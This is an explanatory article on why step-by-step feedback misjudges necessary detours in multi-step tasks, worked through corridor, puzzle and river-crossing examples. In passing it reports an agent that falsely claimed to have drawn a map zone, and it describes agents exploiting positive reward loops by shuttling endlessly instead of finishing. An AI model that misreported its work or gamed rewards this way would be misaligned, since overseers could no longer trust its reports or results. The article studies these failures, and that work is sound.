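# How short-sighted feedback misjudges necessary detours in multi-step tasks

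## Step-by-step feedback and a locked-door example

Step-level feedback means scoring an agent's actions one at a time, or in short stretches, instead of waiting to see whether the whole task succeeds. The agent may be a robot arm, a game-playing program or a language model that writes and runs code. Developers use the scores to train the agent, to pick the best of several attempts, and to catch a run that is going wrong. The scores become unreliable when a task requires a detour, which is a necessary step that looks like a loss at the time.

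Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, observed this problem with software agents that analyze data. One agent had to compare two kinds of prediction model across the datasets of a benchmark. It first opened the results and requested a column named "dataset", which did not exist, so Python raised a KeyError. The agent thereby learned something about the file that it could not have guessed beforehand. Qiu and colleagues classify such errors as recoverable and often necessary. Yet they found that three process reward models (models that score intermediate steps rather than only the final result) penalized these steps, even in runs that went on to reach the right answer.

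The same models also approve bad steps. In one run, the agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a map of proposed roads and saved the picture. The code ran without errors, but the picture contained no such zone, and the judge marked the step as correct. When Qiu and colleagues used the models to choose among 16 attempts at each task, ThinkPRM raised accuracy from 32.67% to 40.00%, but a majority vote among the attempts did at least as well. Both kinds of error probably contributed to this disappointing result.

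The KeyError is a slightly weak example, because a more careful agent could have avoided it by printing the column names first. A stronger example is a *necessary setback*, a drop in a given progress measure that every successful plan from that state must include. A progress measure is any rule for scoring how close a state looks to the goal, such as distance or the share of requirements met. A locked door is enough to create a necessary setback, and in a small enough world one can calculate the exact value of each step.

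### The corridor

Seven cells lie in a row, numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts in cell 3 and has to reach cell 6. A locked door stands between cells 5 and 6. The key is in cell 0, and the agent picks it up on entering that cell. The agent needs the key to pass through the door, and if it tries without the key, it stays in cell 5.

```
  0     1     2     3     4     5  ||  6
 key               start         door  goal
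```

The shortest plan takes nine steps, three left to the key and then six right to the goal. Every successful plan must first move away from the goal to reach the key.

The vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. The notation below largely follows *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023).

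| Term | Meaning | Formula | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next | $s_t$ | The agent's cell, and whether it holds the key |
| Action | What the agent does | $a_t$ | Left or right |
| Step | One action, with the state before it and the state after it | $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ | Cell 3 to cell 2, no key |
| Episode | The whole sequence of steps from the start of the task to its end | $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_H)$ | Nine steps on the shortest plan |
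| Policy | The agent's rule for acting: how likely it is to take each action in each state | $\pi(a \mid s)$ | "Left until you hold the key, then right" |
| Reward | The number the agent receives for a step | $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ | 1 for entering cell 6, otherwise 0 |
| Discount factor | How much of its worth a reward keeps for each step of delay | $0 \le \gamma \le 1$ | 0.9 |
| Return | The sum of rewards over the episode, later ones discounted | $G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t$ | $0.9^8 = 0.430$ on the shortest plan |

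The exponent in the last row is 8 because the sum starts counting at zero, so the ninth step carries eight discounts.

The description of the state should include whether the agent has the key. Cell 3 looks the same to a camera pointed at the floor whether or not the agent has the key, but the agent's situation is very different in the two cases.

### Why anyone scores single steps

A reward that arrives only at the end of a task doesn't show which earlier steps earned it. Working that out is the problem of *credit assignment*. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a training method for language-model agents, leaves this problem unsolved. The agent attempts the same task several times. The method takes each attempt's final reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. As *Self-Credit* (2026) and *GraphHCA* (2026) both point out, it then gives the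 same resulting number to every part of the attempt.

Suppose the agent tries the corridor four times and succeeds twice. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every step of a success gets +1 and every step of a failure gets −1. If one of the successes wandered to the door before it turned back for the key, its two wasted steps get +1. If one of the failures fetched the key but ran out of time on the way back, the steps that fetched it get −1. Over many attempts these errors tend to average out, since steps toward the key appear more often in successes than in failures. Longer tasks require more attempts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running language-model agents, describes a single final reward as growing sparser and noisier per step as tasks lengthen. In robotics, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize signals that only report success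 in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, because such signals don't show whether a robot's current movement advances the task, changes nothing or undoes earlier work.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that an attentive human trainer can consider an action's long-term effects and reward or punish it within moments, so the agent no longer has to trace a distant result back through its history. But the trainer must then know what those long-term effects are. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, identified this as a limit on feedback that rates how good an action is for the rest of the task, because the person giving it has to know roughly how to do the task well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that rewards for outcomes are easy to provide wherever a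 program can check the answer. Rewards for steps carry more information, but they are harder to collect and easier for the agent to exploit if the designer specifies them badly.

### Who the judges are

In the oldest arrangement, a person gives feedback by pressing keys. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to watch a simulated robot cross a small grid at about one move every 0.8 seconds. The workers pressed "/" to give the robot a reward of +1 and "z" to give it −1. Because people react late, the software spread each press over several recent steps.

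Keyboard feedback requires constant attention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a less demanding method, in which people compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and a model learned a reward function from their choices. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds. The written instructions to the raters included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For Hopper, a simulated robot that had to travel right, the instructions also said that moving left was worse than not moving at all. This rule did no harm there because Hopper needed nothing to its left. In the corridor, the same rule would make all three steps toward the key count as worse than standing still.

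Comparisons later became the usual way to tune language models on human opinion. They are now so common, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), that many people treat "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as another name for learning from pairwise preferences.

For step-by-step work on language models, trained judges have taken over much of the labor. Process reward models started from human labels: for the dataset PRM800K, people checked each step of written-out reasoning. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe how later projects produced the labels automatically. In its basic form such a model reads the task $x$ and the solution so far $s_{1:t}$, and returns a number between 0 and 1:

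$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the trained network and $\sigma$ maps its output into that range. The formula includes nothing after step $t$, so any information in the score about the future has to come from what the model learned in training. Other process reward models write a critique before scoring.

General-purpose language models also serve as judges. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) mentions HCAPO, in which a language model critiques an episode after it ends, and AgentPRM, a process reward model that rates an action on both its promise and its progress toward the goal. *TRCA* (2026) scores single transitions against a rubric, on the grounds that a yes-or-no result cannot show how much each action contributed.

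In robotics, some models estimate from camera images how far a task has progressed. Some of these compare the scene before and after a movement and output a positive value for progress or a negative one for regress. Zhang and colleagues warn that such local comparisons can miss dependencies across a long task, and that progress depends on the history as well as the current image. The reward model in *Robometer* (2026) helps detect failures by predicting progress, which falls or stalls when something goes wrong. This works well when an object is dropped or spilled, but a necessary setback can cause the same fall or stall unless the model has learned that the detour is part of the task.

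### What a distance judge does to the corridor

The simplest before-and-after judge scores each step by how much it reduces the distance to the goal. The first three steps of the shortest plan get −1 each, although each brings success one step nearer. Two steps right from the start get +1 each but lead to a locked door. There, pushing at the door gets 0 and turning back gets −1, so the agent scores best by staying where it is.

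To see how wrong this is, one needs a measure of what a state is really worth. The *value* of a state is the return one can expect from it if a given policy acts from there on:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over all possible outcomes under policy $\pi$. Nothing in the corridor is random, so under the best policy the value is 0.9 raised to one less than the number of steps remaining. From the start, nine steps remain, so the value is $0.9^8 = 0.430$. After one step left, eight remain, and the value is $0.9^7 = 0.478$. After one step right, the agent is in cell 4 and has to walk four cells back to the key and then six to the goal. That makes ten steps, so the value is $0.9^9 = 0.387$.

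| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Value without the key | – | 0.531 | 0.478 | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.349 |
| Value with the key | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

Without the key, value rises toward the left while the judge's scores rise toward the door, so the cell beside the door, which looks closest to success, is the worst place in the corridor. Once the agent has the key, both value and the judge's scores rise toward the door. The judge is right about six of the nine steps in the shortest plan, and a test that measured only average accuracy could make it look respectable.

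Value describes states. For a verdict on an action, the usual quantity is the *advantage*: how much better the action is than the policy's average from the same state,

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

where $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return expected after taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. At the start, going left earns nothing at once and leads to a state worth 0.478, one discount away, so its $Q$ is 0.9 × 0.478 = 0.430. That equals the value of the start, and the advantage is 0. Going right has a $Q$ of 0.9 × 0.387 = 0.349 and an advantage of −0.082.

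The step left has an advantage of 0 even though the value rises from 0.430 to 0.478. The rise only reflects that the reward is now one step closer, which the best policy would have brought about anyway. Under an optimal policy, the best action has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative advantages. If the agent instead tossed a coin for its first move and played perfectly from then on, the start would be worth 0.390, left would have an advantage of +0.041 and right −0.041. Left ranks above right under both policies, but the distance judge reverses that order.

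### A short-sighted judge and a short-sighted learner

The distance judge is *myopic*, meaning that its score doesn't account for what a step makes possible later. Learners can also be myopic. Knox and Stone (2013) call a learner fully myopic when it has a discount factor of 0 and so values only the reward for its immediate action. People easily confuse the two kinds of myopia because either one can leave the agent standing at the door.

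A myopic learner fails even with a flawless reward. Under the original scheme, it receives 1 for entering cell 6 and 0 otherwise. In cell 3, the expected immediate reward is 0 for going either left or right, so the learner has no basis for preferring one. Its actions differ in expected immediate reward only in cell 5, and only when it already has the key.

A far-sighted learner can still fail if its feedback is short-sighted. Suppose the distance scores are its only reward and its discount factor is 0.9. Fetching the key and reaching the goal then returns 0.71, while walking to the door and staying there returns 1.90. Adding the reward of 1 at the goal raises the return of the successful plan only to 1.14. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots, the distance scores alone give 2.85 for the full plan and 2.00 for the door, so the best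 policy does fetch the key. (Potential-based shaping, which builds the discount into the progress scores, removes this dependence on the discount factor.) The learner still has to discover the full plan by trial and error, through three steps that the distance scores penalize.

Foresight in the judge can also make up for its absence in the learner. Knox and Stone (2009) built their system, TAMER, on that division of labor: the trainer thinks about long-term effects, and the agent simply picks whichever action it predicts the trainer will like best. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write the same division as a formula,

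$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \right]$$

in which $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. No later reward enters the formula, so all the planning has to come through $r^A$. An overseer who reports the optimal advantages, 0 for left and −0.082 for right, sends even this learner to the key. An overseer who goes by distance sends it to the door, and with a discount factor of 0 the learner has nothing else to correct it.

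## Finding the necessary steps that will look like regress

A designer can look for necessary setbacks before building any judge. This requires a written progress measure, a description of what each action does, and a definition of success that includes any deadline. The result holds only for that measure. In the corridor, the trip to the key is a setback if progress means being near cell 6, but steady progress if it means having fewer steps left on the nine-step route.

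### The test

1. Write the progress measure as a function $\phi(s)$ of the state, with higher numbers for states that look closer to the goal. For the corridor, use minus the distance to cell 6.
2. List the successful plans from the starting state, each as the sequence of states it passes through. Leave out plans that revisit a state, because cutting out a loop never makes a fall larger.
3. For each plan $p$, find the largest fall from any earlier high point:

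$$D(p) = \max_{i \le j}\,[\phi(s_i) - \phi(s_j)]$$

4. Take the smallest of these numbers, $D^* = \min_p D(p)$.
5. For the plan with the smallest fall, count the steps from the high point until the measure regains it.

If $D^*$ is zero, at least one successful plan from that state never loses ground, so no setback is necessary. If $D^*$ is positive, every successful plan loses at least that much ground at some point.

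In the corridor, $D^*$ is 3 and the fall lasts six steps, three to the key and three back. If a clip starts when the agent sets off, a judge that compares its first and last frames will score it as a loss at five steps or fewer, as no change at six, and as a gain only at seven.

When a task has few enough states to map, you can check for necessary setbacks without listing every plan. You can remove from the map every step that lowers the measure, then see whether the agent can still reach the goal. If it can't, the task contains a necessary setback. To find its size, you can restore the removed steps and search again, forbidding only states more than 1 below the plan's highest point so far, then more than 2, and so on until a plan reaches the goal.

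For larger tasks, a designer has to work from recorded runs. One successful run without a fall proves that no setback is necessary, but a hundred successful runs that all contain a fall don't prove that one is, because the falls may only reflect a shared habit.

Simulation can help find states worth checking. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for robots to explain the most important steps toward a goal. The method starts from a state on the best path, makes some random moves in a learned model of the world, and then lets the robot's policy take over. The more often the policy returns to that state, the more this suggests the state is hard to avoid. This is only a first filter, because the policy may return to its usual route even when another exists. The designer still has to check whether the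 measure of progress falls at that state.

### Where the falls come from

The corridor task and the video game Montezuma's Revenge both require the agent to fetch a prerequisite, in each case a key. A small change to the task can remove the need for a setback. If a spare key lay in cell 4 of the corridor, the agent could pick it up on the way to the door and succeed without turning left.

Some tasks require the agent to undo finished work. In the Eight Puzzle, eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one gap. Suppose the goal is to complete the top row, and the measure of progress is how many of tiles 1, 2 and 3 are in place.

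```
1 2 4          1 2 3
7   8    →     8   4
6 3 5          7 6 5
```

Tiles 1 and 2 are already in place, but every solution has to move tile 2. The top right corner has only two neighboring squares, and tile 2 occupies one of them. If tile 2 stays put, tile 4 can leave the corner only by sliding down, and then it is the only tile that can slide back up. *Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985), a study of how programs can learn reusable sequences of moves, gives a 12-move sequence for this position, URDDLULDRRUL, where each letter is the direction in which a tile slides. Tile 1 leaves its place at move 4 and tile 2 at move 5. Tile 3 arrives at move 9, and the other two return at moves 10 and 11. The count goes from 2 down to 0 and then up to 3. A fall of 2 isn't necessary, though. A 15-move alternative never moves tile 1, so its count never drops below 1, and $D^*$ is 1.

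Gathering information can also require moving away from the goal. A delivery robot stands at a fork, four steps from each of two houses, with a parcel for one of them. A notice two steps behind it gives the address, and delivering to the wrong house ends the task. Walking to the notice puts the robot six steps from either house, and it needs two more steps to get back to the fork. If success means delivering correctly every time, this setback of 2 is unavoidable. If guessing is acceptable, the robot can avoid the setback, but reading the notice is still better. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, guessing is worth 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.365, and reading the notice first is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.478. If the robot could instead phone for the address from the fork, its distance wouldn't change during the call, so the test would find no setback, but a distance judge would score the call 0, the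 same as standing idle.

A familiar example in software is a change that temporarily breaks something. A function that returns a price as a plain number might now have to return the price with its currency. Four other parts of the program call it. Of 22 tests, 20 pass at the start. Twelve of these have nothing to do with prices. The other eight, two for each caller, pass only while the caller and the function use the same format. The last two tests pass once the whole change is complete. The change takes five edits, and their order affects how many tests fail along the way.

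| Order of edits | Tests passing, from start to finish | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Function, then four callers | 20, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22 | 8 |
| Two callers, function, two callers | 20, 18, 16, 16, 18, 22 | 4 |
| Four callers, then function | 20, 18, 16, 14, 12, 22 | 8 |

No order does better than 4 if the old and new versions can't exist side by side. If they can, a programmer can add the new function next to the old one, move the callers over one at a time and delete the old function at the end, without any test failing. Anyone judging a coding agent should check for this route before excusing broken tests as a necessary setback.

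Similarly, a deadline can make it necessary to spend a resource. Suppose an agent has 40 coins and needs 100 within 20 hours. Digging by hand earns one coin an hour, digging with a pickaxe earns five, and a pickaxe costs 30. By hand, the agent would have only 60 coins at the deadline. If it buys the pickaxe at once, it drops to 10 coins, is back at 40 after six hours and reaches 100 after 18, so the initial loss of 30 coins is necessary. Without the deadline, the loss would be avoidable, because the agent could reach 100 by digging by hand for 60 hours.

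A different measure removes the fall in every one of these tasks.

| Task | Measure that has to fall | Measure that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Nearness to the goal | Fewest steps left, including the trip to the key |
| Top row of tiles | Tiles in place | Fewest moves left |
| Parcel | Nearness to the right house | Fewest steps left, including the trip to the notice while the address is unknown |
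| Price function | Tests passing | Edits completed, out of five |
| Pickaxe | Coins in hand | Most coins the agent can still have at hour 20 |

Anyone who can compute the right-hand column already knows a good deal about solving the task. Korf makes this point about subgoals of the form "reach a state one move closer to the goal". These subgoals never conflict, but recognizing when the agent has met one requires a brute-force search or an exhaustive table. A table is easy to build for the Eight Puzzle, which has 181,440 states, but the ordinary Rubik's cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹, too many for such a table.

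### Telling a setback from a mistake

A fall in the measure doesn't show whether a step was a good idea. For that, compare the fewest steps needed to finish before and after it. If $N(s)$ is that number from state $s$, a step from $s$ to $s'$ wastes

$$w = 1 + N(s') - N(s)$$

steps. Going left at the start of the corridor wastes 1 + 8 − 9 = 0. Going right wastes 1 + 10 − 9 = 2. Whether those two steps are a harmless detour or a real mistake depends on the slack in the task. With a limit of 12 steps, the agent can afford to wander right once and still finish in 11. A second such detour would bring the total to 13 and lose the task. Some steps, such as delivering the parcel to the wrong house, make success impossible whatever the limit.

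An avoidable drop in passing tests does not always add steps. Changing the price function first breaks more tests than necessary, but it takes five edits, the same as every other order in the table. A designer might still prefer an order that breaks fewer tests, because a half-finished change would be easier to repair.

Steps that gather information need their own check, because a useful question and an idle one can leave the world in the same state. The check is whether any possible answer would change what the agent does next. Reading the notice passes because one address sends the robot left and the other sends it right, but reading it again fails. The KeyError that Qiu and colleagues recorded also passes, because the agent learned that its column name was wrong and had to look for another.

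Whether a step is necessary also depends on what counts as finishing the task. Sakai and colleagues describe a household robot that has been asked to wash a shirt and takes the dirty shirt out of the washing machine, intending to soak it in warm water first to loosen the dirt. This is an unnecessary detour if the job is just to run the shirt through a wash, but it is necessary if the job is to remove a stain that only soaking will shift. In that case, a judge that rewards having the shirt in the machine would mark a necessary step as regress.

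### Sussman's three blocks

Early planning programs had a related difficulty with stacking toy blocks. Gerald Sussman's program HACKER, from the early 1970s, built stacks by treating a goal as a list of separate conditions. As Korf describes it, the program started from the assumption that the conditions could be met independently, then ran "debugging" routines when they interfered. The standard example of such interference, Sussman's anomaly, has three blocks. The program may move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

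```
 Start          Goal

                 A
 C               B
 A   B           C
```

The goal has two conditions, A on B and B on C. The obvious measure of progress is how many of them hold, which is 0 at the start. The table shows the best plan and the two plans that come from finishing one condition before considering the other. The number after each move is how many conditions then hold.

| Plan | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 |
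|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | C to table: 0 | B onto C: 1 | A onto B: 2 | | |
| A on B first | C to table: 0 | A onto B: 1 | A to table: 0 | B onto C: 1 | A onto B: 2 |
| B on C first | B onto C: 1 | B to table: 0 | C to table: 0 | B onto C: 1 | A onto B: 2 |

The starting position contains no necessary setback, since the count never falls in the best plan. A setback becomes necessary only after a premature success. If the program begins by placing B on C, A is at the bottom of a stack of three, and every way of finishing has to take B off again. From there $D^*$ is 1.

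This makes the count a poor measure of single moves. The best opening, C to the table, scores 0. Moving B onto C too early scores +1, although it wastes two steps, and correcting that mistake by taking B off scores −1. A designer who applied the test only to the starting position would miss that penalty, so the test should also cover states reached by plausible wrong turns.

Korf points out that the conflict comes from the choice of conditions, not from the blocks themselves. Adding a third condition, that the bottom block C is on the table, and meeting the conditions from the ground up removes the conflict. A measure that matches this order counts correctly placed blocks from the table upward and stops at the first wrong one. Along the best plan, the count goes 1, 2, 3. Placing B on C while C is still on A leaves the count at 0, so taking B off again doesn't lower it.

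### When subgoals can't stay met

Korf calls a set of subgoals *serializable* if they can be ordered so that no subgoal, once met, has to be undone to meet the rest. Sussman's two conditions are not serializable, because B can be on C in a way that blocks A. Adding the third condition makes them serializable. If a designer measures progress by counting the subgoals met so far in the right order, a serializable set ensures that the count never has to fall, though an agent may still undo finished subgoals unnecessarily.

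The Rubik's cube shows what happens when nobody can find such a set. Korf studied the small version, which has eight corner pieces and 3,674,160 possible states. The natural subgoals are to put the pieces in place one at a time, but all the published solutions he knew of disturbed pieces that were already right, at least temporarily. That might only be a habit of human solvers, but a short proof shows that from some states the number of correct pieces has to fall before the cube is solved. Every twist moves four pieces relative to the other four, so exactly four pieces are in place just before the last twist of any solution. Some unsolved states have five correct pieces, for example when three corners have traded places in a cycle. Every solution from such a state has to pass through one with only four.

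Korf also tested whether the usual progress measures are at least roughly right. A computer search found the true distance from every state to the solution, at most 11 moves and 8.76 on average. He then compared these distances with four measures:

- the number of pieces with the correct position and orientation
- a score with separate points for position and orientation
- the number of neighboring pairs that are correct relative to each other
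- the sum of the moves each piece would need if it were alone

For nearly every value of every measure, the states sharing that value lay within 10% of the overall average distance from the goal. No value identified states even one move closer than average, and the states with the most promising scores were farther away than average. A judge using any of these measures would penalize some detours, and its scores would carry almost no information about progress in general.

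Korf's remedy was to work in stored sequences of moves rather than single moves. Like the one for the Eight Puzzle above, these sequences may disturb earlier subgoals on the way, but each restores them all by the end and meets one more. If one scores the cube only at the ends of these sequences, the number of solved pieces never falls. On the small cube, the program needed 75 sequences, the longest 11 moves, and its solutions averaged 27 moves. That is about three times the average shortest solution, because the program keeps the subgoals in order.

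### People at the river

People judge their own steps by apparent progress too, and a river-crossing puzzle shows where this gets them into trouble. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two. Somebody has to row, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. (Later experimenters often call the travelers hobbits and orcs.) The shortest solution takes 11 crossings. After each one, the number of people on the far bank is

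$$0,\ 2,\ 1,\ 3,\ 2,\ 4,\ 2,\ 4,\ 3,\ 5,\ 4,\ 6$$

with the starting position included. Every return trip lowers the number, since somebody has to bring the boat back. Crossing 6 is the odd one, because it takes two people back. At that point two missionaries and two cannibals are on the far bank with the boat, and one of each is on the near bank.

| Who goes back | Change in number across | Result |
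|---|---|---|
| One missionary | −1 | Illegal |
| One cannibal | −1 | Illegal |
| Two cannibals | −2 | Illegal |
| Two missionaries | −2 | Legal, but undoes crossing 5 |
| One missionary and one cannibal | −2 | Legal, and the only way forward |

Someone who tries to lose as little ground as possible will try illegal moves. Among the legal ones, the measure doesn't distinguish the move that leads forward from the one that leads back. Scoring whole round trips solves most of the problem. Counted after each outward crossing, the totals are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and never fall, although the pair of crossings in the middle still looks like wasted effort. Saul Amarel used this puzzle in the 1960s to study how the formulation of a problem affects the work of solving it.

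John Thomas reported in 1974 that solvers had particular trouble at crossing 6. In 1977 Jeffries, Polson and colleagues, in *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, gave people four versions of the puzzle with different cover stories. The cover story didn't affect how many legal moves people needed, but it greatly affected how many illegal moves they made. In their model, people choose legal moves mainly by *means-ends* reasoning, preferring whatever reduces the visible difference between the current state and the goal. On that account, people stumble at crossing 6 because it increases that difference.

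Schmalhofer and Polson (1986) offer a rival account in *A production system model for human problem solving*. They note that the 1977 model could not handle a larger version of the puzzle, with five missionaries, five cannibals and a three-seat boat, without contrived extra assumptions. Their model adds a strategy that competes with means-ends reasoning, which is to keep missionaries and cannibals balanced on both banks. Chance decides which strategy a person follows at a given moment. The two conflict at crossing 6, where means-ends reasoning favors sending back as few people as possible, while balancing favors sending back the correct pair.

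Schmalhofer and Polson also tested whether people simply fail to picture where a move leads. With the larger puzzle, 80 of their 120 students saw every possible move and its resulting state on the screen. The display didn't help. Students who had it averaged 27.9 legal moves, against 27.1 for those who didn't. Schmalhofer and Polson conclude that people ignored the extra information. The result may be specific to river-crossing puzzles, since *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost* (Knowles and Delaney, 2005) cites an experiment with a different puzzle in which displaying the legal moves reduced both backtracking and solution time.

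Another possibility is that people wrongly assume a rule against going back. JRMF's *River Crossings Teaching Guide* warns that students may think they can't take the same item across more than once. *Pre-schooler's solution of problems with ambiguous sub-goals* (Klahr, 1984) found that four- to six-year-olds' moves on other puzzles fitted a strategy of looking two moves ahead, roughly estimating progress and never backing up. Someone who assumed such a rule would avoid crossing 6 even if they could judge progress perfectly.

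Hutchins and Levin (1981), in *Point of View in Problem Solving*, instead used words like "come" and "go" to infer where solvers imagined themselves standing. They found 14 occasions on which someone was stuck, meaning the person made at least two unproductive moves from the same state with no productive one in between. They could determine the person's viewpoint both when stuck and when breaking through in only four of these, and it had changed in all four. Four cases are very few, and seeing the answer could as easily have caused the change of viewpoint as resulted from it. Their evidence on illegal moves is a little stronger. Solvers failed to notice eight of ten violations on the bank away from their imagined position, compared with one of five on the near bank.

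Penalties can also reduce illegal moves, which Jeffries and colleagues had attributed to overloaded memory. In Knowles and Delaney's experiment, some students had to rate the pleasantness of ten words, shown for three seconds each, whenever they let the orcs outnumber the hobbits. These students made fewer illegal moves, apparently because they checked the rules more carefully, but they still needed as many legal moves to get everyone across.

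## Matching the meaning of the score to the learner

A designer who knows which steps will look like setbacks still has to decide how the agent should use a judge's scores. The same number can serve as a reward to add up, the value of a state, or the advantage of an action. If the judge supplies one of these and the learner treats it as another, the mismatch can make the agent useless even when the judge is good, but it can also compensate for a bad judge.

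Suppose three judges score each step in the corridor. The first gives the value of the state the step leads to, using a discount factor of 0.9 and a value of 1 for the goal. The second gives the step's optimal advantage. The third gives the reduction in distance to the goal.

| Score for a step | Learner that takes the best score now | Learner that adds up the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the new state | Fetches the key and reaches the goal | Fetches the key, then lingers beside the goal |
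| Optimal advantage | Fetches the key and reaches the goal | Fetches the key and reaches the goal |
| Reduction in distance | Gets stuck at the door | Reaches the goal if the discount factor is close to 1 |

The value judge scores every state correctly, but its scores are the wrong training signal for a learner that adds them up. Once that learner has the key, it can move back and forth between cells 4 and 5, receiving scores of 0.9 and 1.0 in turn. With a discount factor of 0.9, those scores total about 9.5, whereas entering the goal gives 1 and ends the episode.

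### A trainer who does the planning

In TAMER, which leaves the planning to the trainer, the agent follows a learned model $\hat R_H(s,a)$ of the reward the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$:

$$a = \arg\max_a \hat R_H(s,a)$$

This amounts to a discount factor of 0, so the agent only has to learn to predict the trainer's key presses, which is much easier than working out long-term returns. Knox and Stone (2014) also write in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that such a model can capture what to do in each state but not what the task is for, so the trainer has to micromanage the agent.

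Knox and Stone noticed that other researchers had made similar choices without commenting on them. Programmers who write a reward function by hand rarely use a discount factor below 0.9, but systems that learned from human reward mostly used 0.7 to 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value.

Knox and Stone's explanation is that people praise more than they punish. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone checked 46 trainers from two of their own projects, and 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total. Eight of them were teaching agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game of Tetris.

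### How praise can keep an agent from finishing

Suppose the agent in the corridor already has the key. Its trainer gives +1 for every step right and −0.5 for every step left. This feedback ranks the two actions correctly, and an agent with a discount factor of 0 walks straight to the goal. But a step left followed by a step right gives a total reward of 0.5, and the agent can repeat this pair of steps. In cell 5, the agent can enter the goal for +1, which ends the episode, or keep stepping back and forth for another 0.5 each time.

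| Discount factor | Return for entering the goal | Return for shuttling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

Above a discount factor of about 0.82, the agent does better by never finishing. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem. A large reward at the goal would help only if it outweighed everything the agent could earn by waiting. Making each punishment as large as the reward it undoes would also remove this loop, but people don't naturally give feedback that way.

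Knox and Stone tested the idea in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), using a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills before it can climb one of them. The task includes a necessary setback, since the car must drive away from its goal to build up speed. They took 19 reward models that people had trained with TAMER and varied only the discount factor. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. Yet all 19 agents collected more predicted human reward per episode at 1 than at 0. However, the trainers had been teaching an agent with a discount factor of 0 and may have adapted their feedback to it.

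In a second experiment, people trained agents that already used the discount factor under test, which removed that complication. Workers on Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each worker a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped after the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Data from 42 trainers remained after exclusions.

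Success fell as the discount factor rose. The published significance tests imply that all 10 agents with a discount factor of 0 reached the water five times, as did 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and only 1 of 7 at 1. The groups are small, but the difference between 0 and 1 is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.0006). The result at 0 also shows that trainers can look ahead well enough to guide an agent along a winding route one step at a time.

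Knox and Stone then searched the 42 learned reward models for loops with a positive total reward and found that 35 models (83.3%) had at least one. Their 2013 paper gives the share as 66.7%, but in the original study that figure is the share of trainers who gave more positive than negative reward. Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward also created a positive loop. Some trainers evidently tried to adapt, including one in the 0.9 group who reported that the robot barely responded to rewards and that only punishment worked.

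### Joining the goal to the start

The loop is attractive because the agent receives no more praise once it reaches the goal. Knox and Stone's remedy was to make the task *continuing*. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start, and later rewards still count. Suppose the corridor trainer gives +1 for every correct step and −0.5 for every wrong one, and the key returns to cell 0 after each success. A full lap then yields 9 over nine steps, an average of 1 per step. Shuttling averages only 0.25 per step, so a far-sighted agent keeps finishing.

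Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment this way with 107 trainers. Success no longer fell as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99, and the rate of full success was highest at 0.99. They described this as the first time a far-sighted agent had been successfully trained by live human reward.

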